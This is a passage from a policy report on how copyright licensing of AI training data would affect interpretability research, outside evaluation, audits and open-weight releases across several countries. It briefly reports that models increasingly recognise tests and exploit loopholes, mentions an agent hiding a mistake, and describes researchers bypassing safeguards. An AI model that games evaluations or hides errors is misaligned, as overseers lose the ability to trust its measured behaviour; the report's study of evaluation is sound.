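Repeating the experiment with openly licensed text looks feasible. The Common Pile is nearly large enough, and Comma's good science scores suggest that a model could learn enough biology from it for the filter to make a difference. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that dangerous knowledge can also appear in news articles, lecture transcripts and exam questions. An experiment on the Common Pile would provide weaker evidence that a filter catches it in those sources.

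Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Rathi and Radford built on the study by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to useful abilities. The filter worked better as the models got larger, which Rathi and Radford could discover only by training models of several sizes.

Removing text from the training data can also change what a model does with the remaining text. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, adding one person's details to the training data made a model memorise other people's details about 7.5 times as much. Deleting some people's details could also increase memorisation of the rest. Rightsholders who withdraw their work from training would change the data in a similar way, and the rule that let them do so would also make the side effects harder to study.

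### Do the weights contain copies?

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so other researchers can compare the filtered and unfiltered versions without training anything. This depends on whether people can lawfully share weights. Courts in London and Munich took different views of this question a week apart in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's responses to simple prompts. According to PwC's *LG München*, it ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It therefore treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as copies, and held that it made no difference that the model stored them only as probabilities. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics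 on any infrastructure in Germany. The case is now before a higher court in Munich.

The same court went further in 2026, when GEMA won a case about six songs against the American music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to an MP3, a compressed file that loses some detail but still contains the song. They also found that offering the model to the public was itself an infringement. Suno runs its model as a service, but the same reasoning could apply to a website that offers weights for download.

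The London case was Getty's lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. After dropping its claim about training, Getty argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. The High Court disagreed, finding that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2025).

The two courts disagree less than these results suggest. Burges Salmon notes that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, so the judge didn't have to decide how the law treats a model that has memorised a work. An English court could accept the Getty ruling and still find that a model that can reproduce a whole song contains a copy of it.

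If other courts follow Munich, anyone who downloads a model that has memorised a song also copies the song, and a site that hosts the weights may be offering the song to the public. A company that runs a chatbot can filter its answers. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reads an EU adviser's opinion on Google's Gemini as a signal that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles. Developers who release weights can't rely on filters, because users can remove them. Suppressing the song after training is also unreliable, since O'Brien and colleagues found that further fine-tuning, even on unrelated text, quickly undid one of the best suppression methods. The surest solution is to prevent memorisation during training, as Apertus's developers tried to do, but this only helps with new models.

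The Munich approach also affects research on memorisation. The court in the Suno case heard about academic work on extracting training data from models. A researcher who shows that an open-weight model can reproduce a novel gives the novel's publisher evidence for getting the model taken down. However, because a rightsholder has to prove memorisation work by work, many research models may never face a claim.

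Under the High Court's approach, British researchers can keep downloading models trained abroad, at least if the models don't store protected works, so a British licence requirement for training would have little direct effect on the weights they can study. But the judge allowed Getty to appeal because the point was "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

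Getty's argument would affect more models than the Munich rulings do. Getty argues that weights are an infringing copy if training the model in Britain would have infringed copyright, whether or not the model memorised anything. That could cover most open-weight models, since nearly all were trained on unlicensed web pages. According to Paul, Weiss, the High Court held that offering weights for download to people in Britain counts as importing them. Under British law, anyone who imports an infringing copy for more than private use is liable if they have reason to know it infringes. If Getty wins, both the company that released the weights and a university that downloads them for its laboratory could be liable.

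### Would open weights come from somewhere else?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a requirement to license training data in Europe or the United States might not affect the strongest models that researchers can download. American and European developers would have to pay for text or stop releasing weights, and researchers would rely more on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies.

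How far this would work depends on what the law regulates. A rule about copying during training doesn't apply to a training run in Hangzhou, but a rule that treats weights as copies applies when someone in Germany downloads them, wherever the developer trained the model. Training abroad may not protect the developer either, since the Munich court was willing to judge Suno's training in the United States and rejected the company's fair use defence. German researchers could still find the weights on a foreign website, but their universities might forbid them to download a model that a court had ruled against.

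Chinese models are good subjects for many studies. Alibaba's model worked well for finding character traits, and where a network was trained matters little to a researcher studying how it stores facts. The change would matter more for other studies. For example, China's content rules make its models a poor guide to how American chatbots handle politics. Barez and colleagues also warn that a steering direction found in one model may not work in another. If most models came from a few companies, researchers would find it harder to tell which findings apply to language models in general and which apply only to one company's models.

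The supply would also depend on those companies continuing to release models. Tan and colleagues point out that a company can stop whenever it likes and that the Llama licence allows Meta to revoke permission. Both facts also weaken the case against licensing, because companies may stop releasing weights for reasons unrelated to copyright. There is little evidence on how much copyright risk affects these decisions compared with competition or safety, so the size of the effect is a guess.

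### How long would existing models remain useful?

If a licence requirement applied only to future training and left existing weights online, most interpretability researchers could keep working for some time, because they already have the models and need only small amounts of text to study them.

Old models stay useful for studying basic mechanisms. Researchers still use Pythia more than three years after its release. Barez and colleagues still use a 2022 discovery about induction heads as one of their main case studies. Induction heads are parts of a network that help it continue a pattern, so that after "A B C A B" it predicts "C". In the models studied, they formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Different training runs of the same model generally develop similar abilities at similar stages, which suggests that such findings aren't accidents of one run. In 2025,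 O'Brien and colleagues chose Pythia's 2023 design for their new models, without trying to match the best models of that size.

Old models are much less useful for studying new behaviour. Researchers can't use Pythia to study how an AI agent hides a mistake during a day-long programming task, because Pythia can't do the task. Abilities can also appear suddenly as models grow, so researchers may not be able to predict what a larger model will do by studying a small one. Mozilla puts the gap between open and closed models at about four months. If developers stopped releasing weights and closed models kept improving at the same pace, that gap would grow to about 16 months after a year. Researchers could still learn how language models work in general, but each year their findings would apply less to the models people use.

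A rule for future training would affect retraining experiments immediately. Each experiment copies the training text again, so the rule would apply even if the researchers had downloaded the dataset years before.

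## What would outside evaluation lose or gain?

Most outside evaluators send prompts to a finished model and grade its answers, which requires no licence for the training data. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an online interface. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, answers to a questionnaire and the model's unedited reasoning. METR's list of what it received does not include any training text.

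But prompting reveals less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. Evaluators who want to examine more of a developer's work, including its training data, are more likely to be affected by licensing rules.

### Checking whether a model has seen the test

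People copy the questions from published tests into papers, code repositories and forums, and developers then collect those pages as training data. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is. On a test of refusals, a model can look safer than it is, because a model trained on the test's harmful requests may refuse them but comply with slightly different ones.

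Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions and can search the training data. Software splits each question into every run of 13 consecutive words, so a 40-word question gives 28 runs, and flags the question if any run appears in the data. OpenAI used runs of 8 to 13 words when it checked GPT-3 in 2020. Say the search flags 200 questions, and the model correctly answers 180 of those and 560 of the other 800. Then

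score on all questions = (180 + 560) / 1,000 = 74%

score on unflagged questions = 560 / 800 = 70%

The model got 90 percent of the flagged questions right, but those questions may be easier. To find out, the evaluator can give both groups to a second model whose training data contains none of the questions. If the second model also does 20 points better on the flagged group, memorisation probably doesn't explain the first model's higher score there. The evaluator also has to read some of the matching documents, because a question may quote a well-known passage that appears online without the answer. Exact matching misses questions that somebody has translated or reworded.

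Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model has already seen a test's questions, even without access to its training data. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school maths problems to match a popular published test, and some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new ones. In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a method that uses the order of the questions. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the test file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model has never seen the file, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to rank as the most probable, so the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first by luck.

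Writing new problems is expensive, and the order method works only if the developer reveals the model's probabilities and the model was trained on the questions in sequence. Neither method identifies the document that leaked the test. Evaluators who lost access to training data could still use these methods to check for contamination, but the checks would be weaker.

Licensing might also reduce contamination. A developer that trained mainly on books and newspapers bought from publishers would pick up fewer copies of test questions than one that trained on the open web. Nobody seems to have measured this difference. Licensing an archive of exam papers would increase contamination.

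### Confidential training data

A developer may not be free to show its training data to an evaluator, even if it wants to. A licence to use an archive only for training models doesn't clearly allow an outsider to read it. Sellers have a legitimate reason for such limits, since every extra reader could leak text they hope to sell again. Few data contracts are public, so it is unclear how often confidentiality terms would prevent an inspection.

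The terms that evaluators sign are easier to find. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, checkpoints and "relevant training data", and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

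Under terms like these, an evaluator who found 30 test questions in a licensed archive could probably publish a corrected score but might have to leave out the archive's name, in which case other researchers would have to trust the correction. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under tighter conditions. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Licensed data would give developers another reason to ask for such conditions, though they already have several.

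### Copyrighted text in the tests

Evaluators copy other people's work too. MMLU, the test used to compare Comma and Apertus with other models, contains questions taken from free online sources, including practice material for the American medical licensing exam. A researcher testing whether a model has memorised a novel also needs a copy of the novel.

Rightsholders sometimes object. In January 2025 the hosting site Hugging Face disabled its main copy of MATH after a takedown notice from Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition maths. Developers had used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, for years to compare models. Other copies stayed online, so the takedown was mostly an inconvenience.

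A licence requirement limited to training wouldn't cover test sets, but one that covered any use of a work with AI might. Commercial evaluators would be in the weakest position. An audit firm charging a developer probably couldn't rely on Britain's non-commercial research exception. In the EU, the firm would have to respect opt-outs under Article 4, and it isn't obvious that testing a model counts as data mining. A university could run the same test under the research exception.

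Evaluators can limit the problem by keeping their tests private. That avoids distributing the text to the public and keeps the questions out of future training data, but other researchers can't check the tests for mistakes.

### Fewer companies to ask

If licence fees left fewer frontier developers, each would have more power over evaluators. A researcher who loses access to one company in a dispute can still study seven others if there are eight developers, but only two if there are three. Researchers who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it.

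Developers already set most of the terms of outside evaluation. Tan and colleagues note that some offer evaluators credits worth $1,000 or more, as the EU's code of practice for AI developers encourages. They add that these developers may still monitor what evaluators do, and they also point to Anthropic's limits on how other companies' products can use its developer tools. Such rules can hinder testing even when they make commercial sense.

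A smaller industry would be easier for a government to supervise, since officials could inspect three companies more thoroughly than thirty. This would help the public only if the government inspected them, and it wouldn't give academics access.

### What disclosure laws have produced

A developer has to know which works it uses in order to pay for them, so a licence requirement would push developers to keep better records. Those records could help evaluators, even if licensing raised the price of training. Two laws already require developers to publish information about their training data, with modest results so far.

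Under the EU's AI Act, developers must publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training content, using an official template. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for these summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office couldn't enforce it until August 2026, and older models have until August 2027. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required.

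The search found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. Blankvoort and colleagues graded them against 242 criteria. The transparency score covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and the usefulness score covers whether readers can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
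| Bielik | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Small and public developers did well, which suggests that the paperwork isn't too hard for them. Microsoft's document answered a question about its use of public data by saying that the company "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant this document to be its official summary. They graded the documents' contents but didn't check those contents against the training data.

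Bria's high score is a reason to doubt that licensing will bring transparency. Bria trains only on licensed data, and Blankvoort and colleagues observe that the template requires relatively little information about such data. A developer could therefore replace web text with licensed archives and disclose less to evaluators than before, while still complying fully with the rule.

Even an excellent summary wouldn't be enough for the contamination check described above. For text collected from the web, the template asks large developers to list the domains that supplied the most content, up to the top tenth. A listed domain shows that a developer collected pages from a forum, but not whether those pages included a particular test question.

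California's AB 2013 has required similar documentation since January 2026. Developers must describe their datasets in general terms, including where they came from, whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. They may give dataset sizes as ranges. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with short, general descriptions. xAI sued the state at the end of 2025, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets. The disclosures give evaluators useful background on the kinds of data a model was trained on, but evaluators can't use them to confirm or rule out that the training data included a specific document.

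The records a licensing rule requires would be more useful to outside evaluators if they listed individual works. Developers would need such a list to pay a fee per work, but not to pay a share of revenue. A revenue share, which is the easiest kind of fee for small laboratories, may therefore also produce the least informative records.

### Inspecting training data in a lawsuit

Copyright lawsuits have given some outsiders much better access. In American litigation, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and a confidentiality clause in a contract doesn't usually prevent this. Judges instead limit who may see the material and what they may do with it.

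In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed on how the authors' lawyers and experts could inspect its training data. OpenAI would put the data on a computer without internet access, in a secure room at its San Francisco office. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their phones outside. They could take notes but couldn't copy training text into them.

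OpenAI gave the *New York Times* access through two virtual machines, which are isolated computers simulated by software. In November 2024, after the newspaper's side had spent more than 150 hours searching the data, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one machine. They recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or file names, so experts had to redo much of the work. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change the lawyers had requested.

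These arrangements show that a developer can let critics search a frontier model's training data without handing over a copy. An evaluator could check for contamination in the same kind of room. The incident also shows why the evaluator should control the workspace, or at least keep a separate record of its results.

Court inspections are a poor substitute for research in other respects. They are available only to people with a lawsuit, and they cover only evidence relevant to it. The experts usually can't publish what they find, apart from whatever enters the public record. If a licence requirement settled the legal dispute, there might be fewer lawsuits and so fewer inspections. A rule that let rightsholders conduct audits would replace some of this access, but the auditors would look for works used without payment rather than safety tests that had leaked into the training data.

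Evaluators would also have to protect their private test questions, which a developer could learn if they searched for them on its machine. Both sides could instead convert every 13-word run in their text into a hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the text but very hard to reverse, and then compare the codes. The developer could recognise a code only if it had the matching words or guessed them, so the comparison would reveal exact matches without exposing the rest of the test. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer had included all its data.

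### Legal protection for testers

Testers often deliberately do what a model's terms of service forbid, such as coaxing it into giving dangerous advice. A developer can respond by suspending their accounts or, in theory, by suing them. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

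Copyright law adds another risk, because the American ban on breaking digital locks also covers software. Supporters of AI testing asked for an exemption so that researchers could bypass a model's safeguards to study bias and other harmful outputs. In October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office took the researchers' concerns seriously but found that most of their difficulties came from the platforms' terms, account bans and limits on use, which an exemption wouldn't remove. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

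Progress since then has been mostly voluntary. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group called for a standard way to report flaws in AI models, including flaws that affect several companies' models. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find security flaws, published a template safe harbour for AI research. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

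A licence requirement could make protection for outside researchers more important. Some sellers limit how much of their text a model may repeat, and developers enforce such limits by filtering the model's answers. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has memorised a book may have to get round the filter. The developer might then accuse the researcher of hacking, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it accused the *New York Times* of paying someone to hack its products after the newspaper got ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. Unlike the *Times*, a doctoral student probably couldn't afford lawyers to answer such an accusation.

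### Are auditors that developers choose independent?

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 the companies must also have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The deadlines implement an accord the companies signed in September. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the announced deadlines concerns training-data records.

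The accord also leaves the auditors' role vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could approve controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope so narrow that it missed the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from accreditation rules, but her description of the gap is fair. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

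Being chosen and paid by a client doesn't automatically disqualify an auditor. Large companies choose and pay the accountants who check their finances. But securities law bars those accountants from auditing their own work, a public regulator inspects them, and they must follow standards the client can't change. AI auditors have no equivalent rules yet.

OpenAI's relationships with the organisations now working inside it vary widely. It lets METR set its own priorities within an agreed training run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. He welcomes the programme overall but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam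 Altman, promised in September.

Personal ties can compromise an evaluator even when no money changes hands. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The objection about authority is stronger, because it would apply to any evaluator, even one whose staff had no ties to the company. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work.

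An auditor hired under the accord will be external, but its independence will depend on a contract that the developer helps to write. It may still be the only outsider who can inspect licensed training data, because a developer can plausibly treat a firm it pays as a contractor under its data licences. A university researcher who wants to publish without the developer's approval cannot get access this way. A licence requirement could therefore leave more of the evidence about what models learned from with people who need the developer's permission to discuss it.

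## Which licensing designs would keep independent research possible?

Independent researchers need a licensing law that lets them copy text to train a model, share the dataset, publish the weights, and let others build products on them. Lawmakers have focused on the copying. The same law could affect a university lab that trains small models for experiments, a nonprofit that publishes everything it makes, and a startup that hopes to sell a model quite differently.

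### India's blanket licence

India has the most detailed government plan. In December 2025, a committee of its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper on AI training. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025) explains that, under the plan, developers could train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and rightsholders could not refuse. The committee rejected an opt-out because small creators often don't know how to object and can't detect copying. It rejected voluntary licensing because the web has too many copyright owners to negotiate with.

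A developer would train its model before paying for the data. It would file a summary of the kinds and sources of data it used. Once it commercialised the model, it would owe a fixed share of its global gross revenue, according to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (European Commission's IP Helpdesk, 2025). KNN India reports that a government-appointed body would set the rate, subject to court review. A single nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money, use the developers' summaries to divide it among types of work, and distribute it through copyright societies. Authors outside those societies could register their works and claim a share. Developers would also owe royalties on models they already sell.

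This plan would work much like a research exception for a university laboratory, which could train on books and newspapers without asking or paying anyone. A startup would owe nothing until it had customers. The plan would help less with publishing datasets. The licence covers training, but publishing the works would let anyone read them for free, so a nonprofit would probably need separate permission to share its data.

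The licence's value also depends on what counts as lawful access. Arul George Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, gives the example of a law journal database subscription that allows only personal use. If training on those articles counts as unlawful access, a publisher could regain its veto by changing its terms, then sell AI licences separately. A university that subscribes to thousands of journals would then gain much less from the blanket licence.

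Scaria also doubts that India should license training at all. India's statutory licence for radio covers broadcasts that would otherwise infringe copyright, but when he wrote, nobody had settled whether training infringes. The Delhi High Court's provisional finding in July 2026 that OpenAI's training was fair dealing has since strengthened his argument. He calls the royalty a tax on AI developers and expects big music labels and publishers to get most of the benefit. He suggests that if India wants such a tax, it should impose one openly and spend the money more widely.

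Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, sat on the committee and dissented. It called the royalty a "tax or levy on innovation", according to The Northlines. It wanted developers to be free to mine anything not behind a paywall, according to a newspaper report on LexisNexis. The information technology ministry supported the plan, Storyboard18 reports. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade group, compares the charge to a digital services tax, because it would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and not on how much Indian work the company used.

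Reddy (2026), in *Takshashila Policy Advisory*, concedes that the plan would probably help Indian companies that train models. He worries more about the many Indian companies that build applications on foreign models, because those models' developers might leave India to avoid paying. He doubts that CRCAT could verify the owners of billions of items, and he objects that a single collective would prevent rival groups of data owners from competing to get their members a better price.

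Reddy prefers an exception for everyone, with a machine-readable opt-out and voluntary cooperatives that bargain for data owners. A startup might pay less under his scheme, but a university could be worse off than under the government's plan. The exception would treat all purposes alike, so a website that opted out would be closed to researchers too.

He also passes on a warning that a mandatory licence could conflict with Creative Commons and similar licences. If the royalty applied to every commercial model, whatever its training data, a company that sold a model trained only on the Common Pile would pay as much as one that trained on new novels. It would then have less reason to use or support openly licensed text.

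The plan seems to have stalled. The committee had promised a second paper, on the copyright status of what AI produces, by February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had yet to prepare it. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents rightsholders' organisations, says India has not moved forward with the licence since the US government, the creative industries and technology companies all opposed it. That opposition may also have delayed the second paper, but this is a guess, since that paper covers a different subject.

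### Who pays when a company sells a university's model?

Charging only for commercial use protects a laboratory that keeps its model private. If the laboratory publishes the weights, whether it is still protected depends on who has to pay when other people make money from them.

Suppose a university trains the $146,000 model from the earlier example under India's licence and puts the weights online for free. Forty companies fine-tune it, and each earns $20 million a year from the result. At an illustrative royalty of 5 percent, their combined revenue of $800 million would produce $40 million a year for rightsholders. Lawmakers could assign that bill in several ways:

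| Who owes the royalty | University's yearly bill | Each company's yearly bill | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university, on everyone's sales | $40 million | Nothing | Universities stop publishing weights |
| The university, on its own sales | Nothing | Nothing | Companies get nonprofits to train for them |
| Each seller, on its own sales | Nothing | $1 million | Open release is safe and rightsholders get paid |

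Under the first rule, the university would owe about 274 times its computing bill every year because of sales it neither made nor controlled. The second rule protects the university but gives companies an obvious way to avoid paying. Only the third works for both researchers and rightsholders, and it requires a law that charges whoever earns money from a model, even if somebody else trained it. A royalty that applies only to "AI developers" might not cover a company that just downloaded the weights.

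Charging sellers has its own problems. If a supermarket adds a chatbot based on the university's model, a royalty on its total revenue would include its grocery sales, and few companies would risk using open models. The royalty therefore has to apply only to revenue from the model, which is hard to measure when the chatbot is free. The same revenue could also be charged twice. If a startup earns $20 million and pays $8 million of it to another company to run the model, a 5 percent royalty on both comes to $1.4 million, or 7 percent of the startup's sales. Letting the startup deduct the royalty its supplier has already paid, much as businesses do with value-added tax, would bring the total back to $1 million.

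Sellers would also need to describe training data they never handled. This requirement would favour fully open models, because a seller could copy the details from the published dataset, while the developer of an open-weight model might have published nothing the seller could use.

A cautious university could instead release its weights for non-commercial use only. That might protect the university from claims over other people's sales, but it would stop commercial audit firms from using the model to develop safety tests.

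A university needs to know the rule before it publishes a model, because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A law could state that free release does not count as commercialisation and that whoever releases a model doesn't owe royalties on other people's revenue. The protection would also have to cover claims that the weights contain copies. Otherwise a rightsholder could drop the royalty claim and sue over memorised text instead.

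### Australia's options

Australia has no broad fair use defence, so developers generally need permission to train models on copyrighted work there. In October 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that the government had ruled out a free exception for text and data mining. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* reports that in July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised artists control over the use and price of their work. At the time, the government was considering statutory, collective and voluntary licensing.

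In September, independent senator David Pocock revealed confidential consultation documents containing proposals much more favourable to developers, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). Under one option, a company that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material whose owner hadn't protected it. Under the other, called extended collective licensing, a company would sign deals with collecting societies, which could also license the work of non-members in the same industry. Under both options, creators who wanted to opt out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

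Requiring a minimum number of deals would be the worst of these rules for small developers. OpenAI and Meta might already be partway to the minimum because they have agreements with News Corp, which owns many Australian newspapers. A university would have to negotiate with companies that have little to gain from a small customer before it could use even an unprotected web page. In ProMarket, Mark Lemley and Jacob Noti-Victor suggest that large AI firms may buy licences they don't need to raise their rivals' costs. A legal minimum would make that strategy more effective, because rivals would have to buy licences too. The government could exempt research or set a lower minimum for small developers.

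Extended collective licensing is more promising, since one contract could cover most books or most recorded music, and a collecting society could charge universities less. But each kind of work needs a society to represent it, and no obvious body represents people who write about their hobbies on web forums. Their posts are roughly the kind of text that openly licensed collections lack.

By mid-November the choice was between the minimum number of deals and payments into a central fund for creators, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). A university would pay nothing into a fund if contributions depended on revenue, but a flat fee could exclude it.

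Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, has suggested separating permission to train from payment to creators. Its chief executive describes the scheme in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026). A developer would buy a permit to train in Australia, and the fee would go into the general budget. A separate fund would pay creators, much as Australia already compensates authors whose books are in public libraries. Nobody would need to work out which book had contributed to which model. But the permit and its conditions are designed for companies building large data centres, so universities would need a cheaper version.

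Rightsholders reacted angrily. In a letter from the News/Media Alliance (2026), more than 60 signatories told Albanese that the government's ideas amounted to the exception it had already ruled out and would destroy a growing licensing market. They feared Australia would become a place "to launder infringement worldwide". The Digital Creators Coalition added that other countries might refuse to import models trained there. If they did, an Australian university could lawfully train a model that European or American colleagues couldn't safely download.

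Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, wants companies to negotiate or go to court. He points out that supermarkets deal with far more suppliers than AI companies seem willing to. The comparison is fair for publishers but less so for the web. Sims also warned that foreign rightsholders could argue that the reforms take their property without the "just terms" the constitution requires.

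The government expects to have draft legislation in early 2027. Until it passes a law, Australian researchers need permission unless an existing exception or the education licence covers them.

### Bills and proposals in the United States and Europe

In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, one of the strictest American proposals. It would let people sue over the use of their copyrighted works or personal data to train generative AI without their express prior consent. The bill would require consent even for models that earn no money, so a university that trained on web pages could be sued unless Congress added an exemption. A milder bill, the TRAIN Act, would help copyright owners subpoena training records. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, though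 their sponsors could reintroduce them.

Only the Commission can normally propose an EU law, but member governments began discussing one in the Council of the EU in 2025, when Denmark chaired it and sent out a questionnaire on AI licensing. The Council wanted creators to receive proper payment and developers "of all sizes" to have competitive access to good data. Judging by the objections in *Update on AI & Copyright* (2026), from the German industry association Bitkom, the ideas under discussion by July 2026 included registries of works, a trusted intermediary and blanket payments. Bitkom wants the EU to let its existing transparency rules take effect first.

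Another idea is to presume that a developer used a work unless the developer can show otherwise. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which is separate from the EU and can't pass binding laws, favours this for commercial systems whose developers don't meet transparency requirements. That version would largely spare researchers. A presumption that also covered research models would do little harm to groups that publish their data, because they could show exactly what they had used, but it would be harder on a small laboratory with poor records.

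PACE also supports final-offer arbitration, in which each side proposes a price and an arbitrator must choose one of the two. This discourages extreme demands and could help a startup facing a large publisher, but a hearing could easily cost more than a university wanted to spend on the text.

### Compulsory and standard-access licences

Kristelia García, a law professor, proposes a licence that applies only if a publisher sells exclusively to one AI company. The exclusive deal could last a limited time, perhaps six months. After that, any developer could use the same material at a price set by a public body, and the publisher couldn't refuse.

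García calls this a "compulsory access license" and bases it on the penalty default, a legal rule designed to be unattractive enough that people negotiate their way out of it. The statutory price would be somewhat lower than what publishers would get in a fair private deal. For example, if a publisher could earn $100 from each of several customers, the public body might set the price at $80. The publisher could avoid the lower price by selling to several developers from the start.

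This plan might help a startup, but the licence would probably apply to very little text. García describes the deals with Reddit and News Corp as exclusive, but both companies have sold to more than one developer, and Radsch found exclusivity extremely rare. A publisher that sold to two large companies for $50 million each and ignored everyone else would not trigger the licence. Even a lower statutory price could be far too high for a university. García doesn't discuss whether licensees could share the data or publish the weights.

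*Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (Peukert, 2025) proposes that a public authority or collecting body sell all qualified developers a blanket licence for copyrighted web material on the same terms. A rate-setting body would review the fee regularly, using evidence on how much different types of data improve models, and larger firms would pay more in total. In Peukert's study for the European Parliament (2025), a statutory licence produced the best overall results for society under most of the assumptions he tested. He also concluded that AI companies would pass most of the royalties on to their users.

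The Parliament did not take his advice. In March 2026 it passed a non-binding resolution that called for fair payment but rejected a global licence in return for a flat fee.

Peukert's licence would save a startup thousands of negotiations, but the details matter more for researchers. A volunteer group might not count as "qualified". A $1 million fee charged to everyone would be non-discriminatory but still about seven times the university's computing bill. His remark that larger firms would pay more suggests that fees would vary with size, so a university could pay almost nothing. He doesn't set a rate for research or say whether the licence would cover published weights.

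Both proposals are about competition between companies, and they leave these questions open. Adding a research tier would be fairly simple. The public body could set the fee at zero for developers with no revenue from their models, and the law could let those developers share the dataset with any other licence holder. A second laboratory could then check the first one's work without negotiating separately for each source.

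### Shared datasets and secure facilities

A government could also pay for text once and let many groups use it through a public data bank. Training licences don't always include the right to share the text. GPT-NL's agreements with Dutch publishers, for example, allow training but not publication of their articles. A data bank would have to buy the right to share from the start, and sellers would charge more for it.

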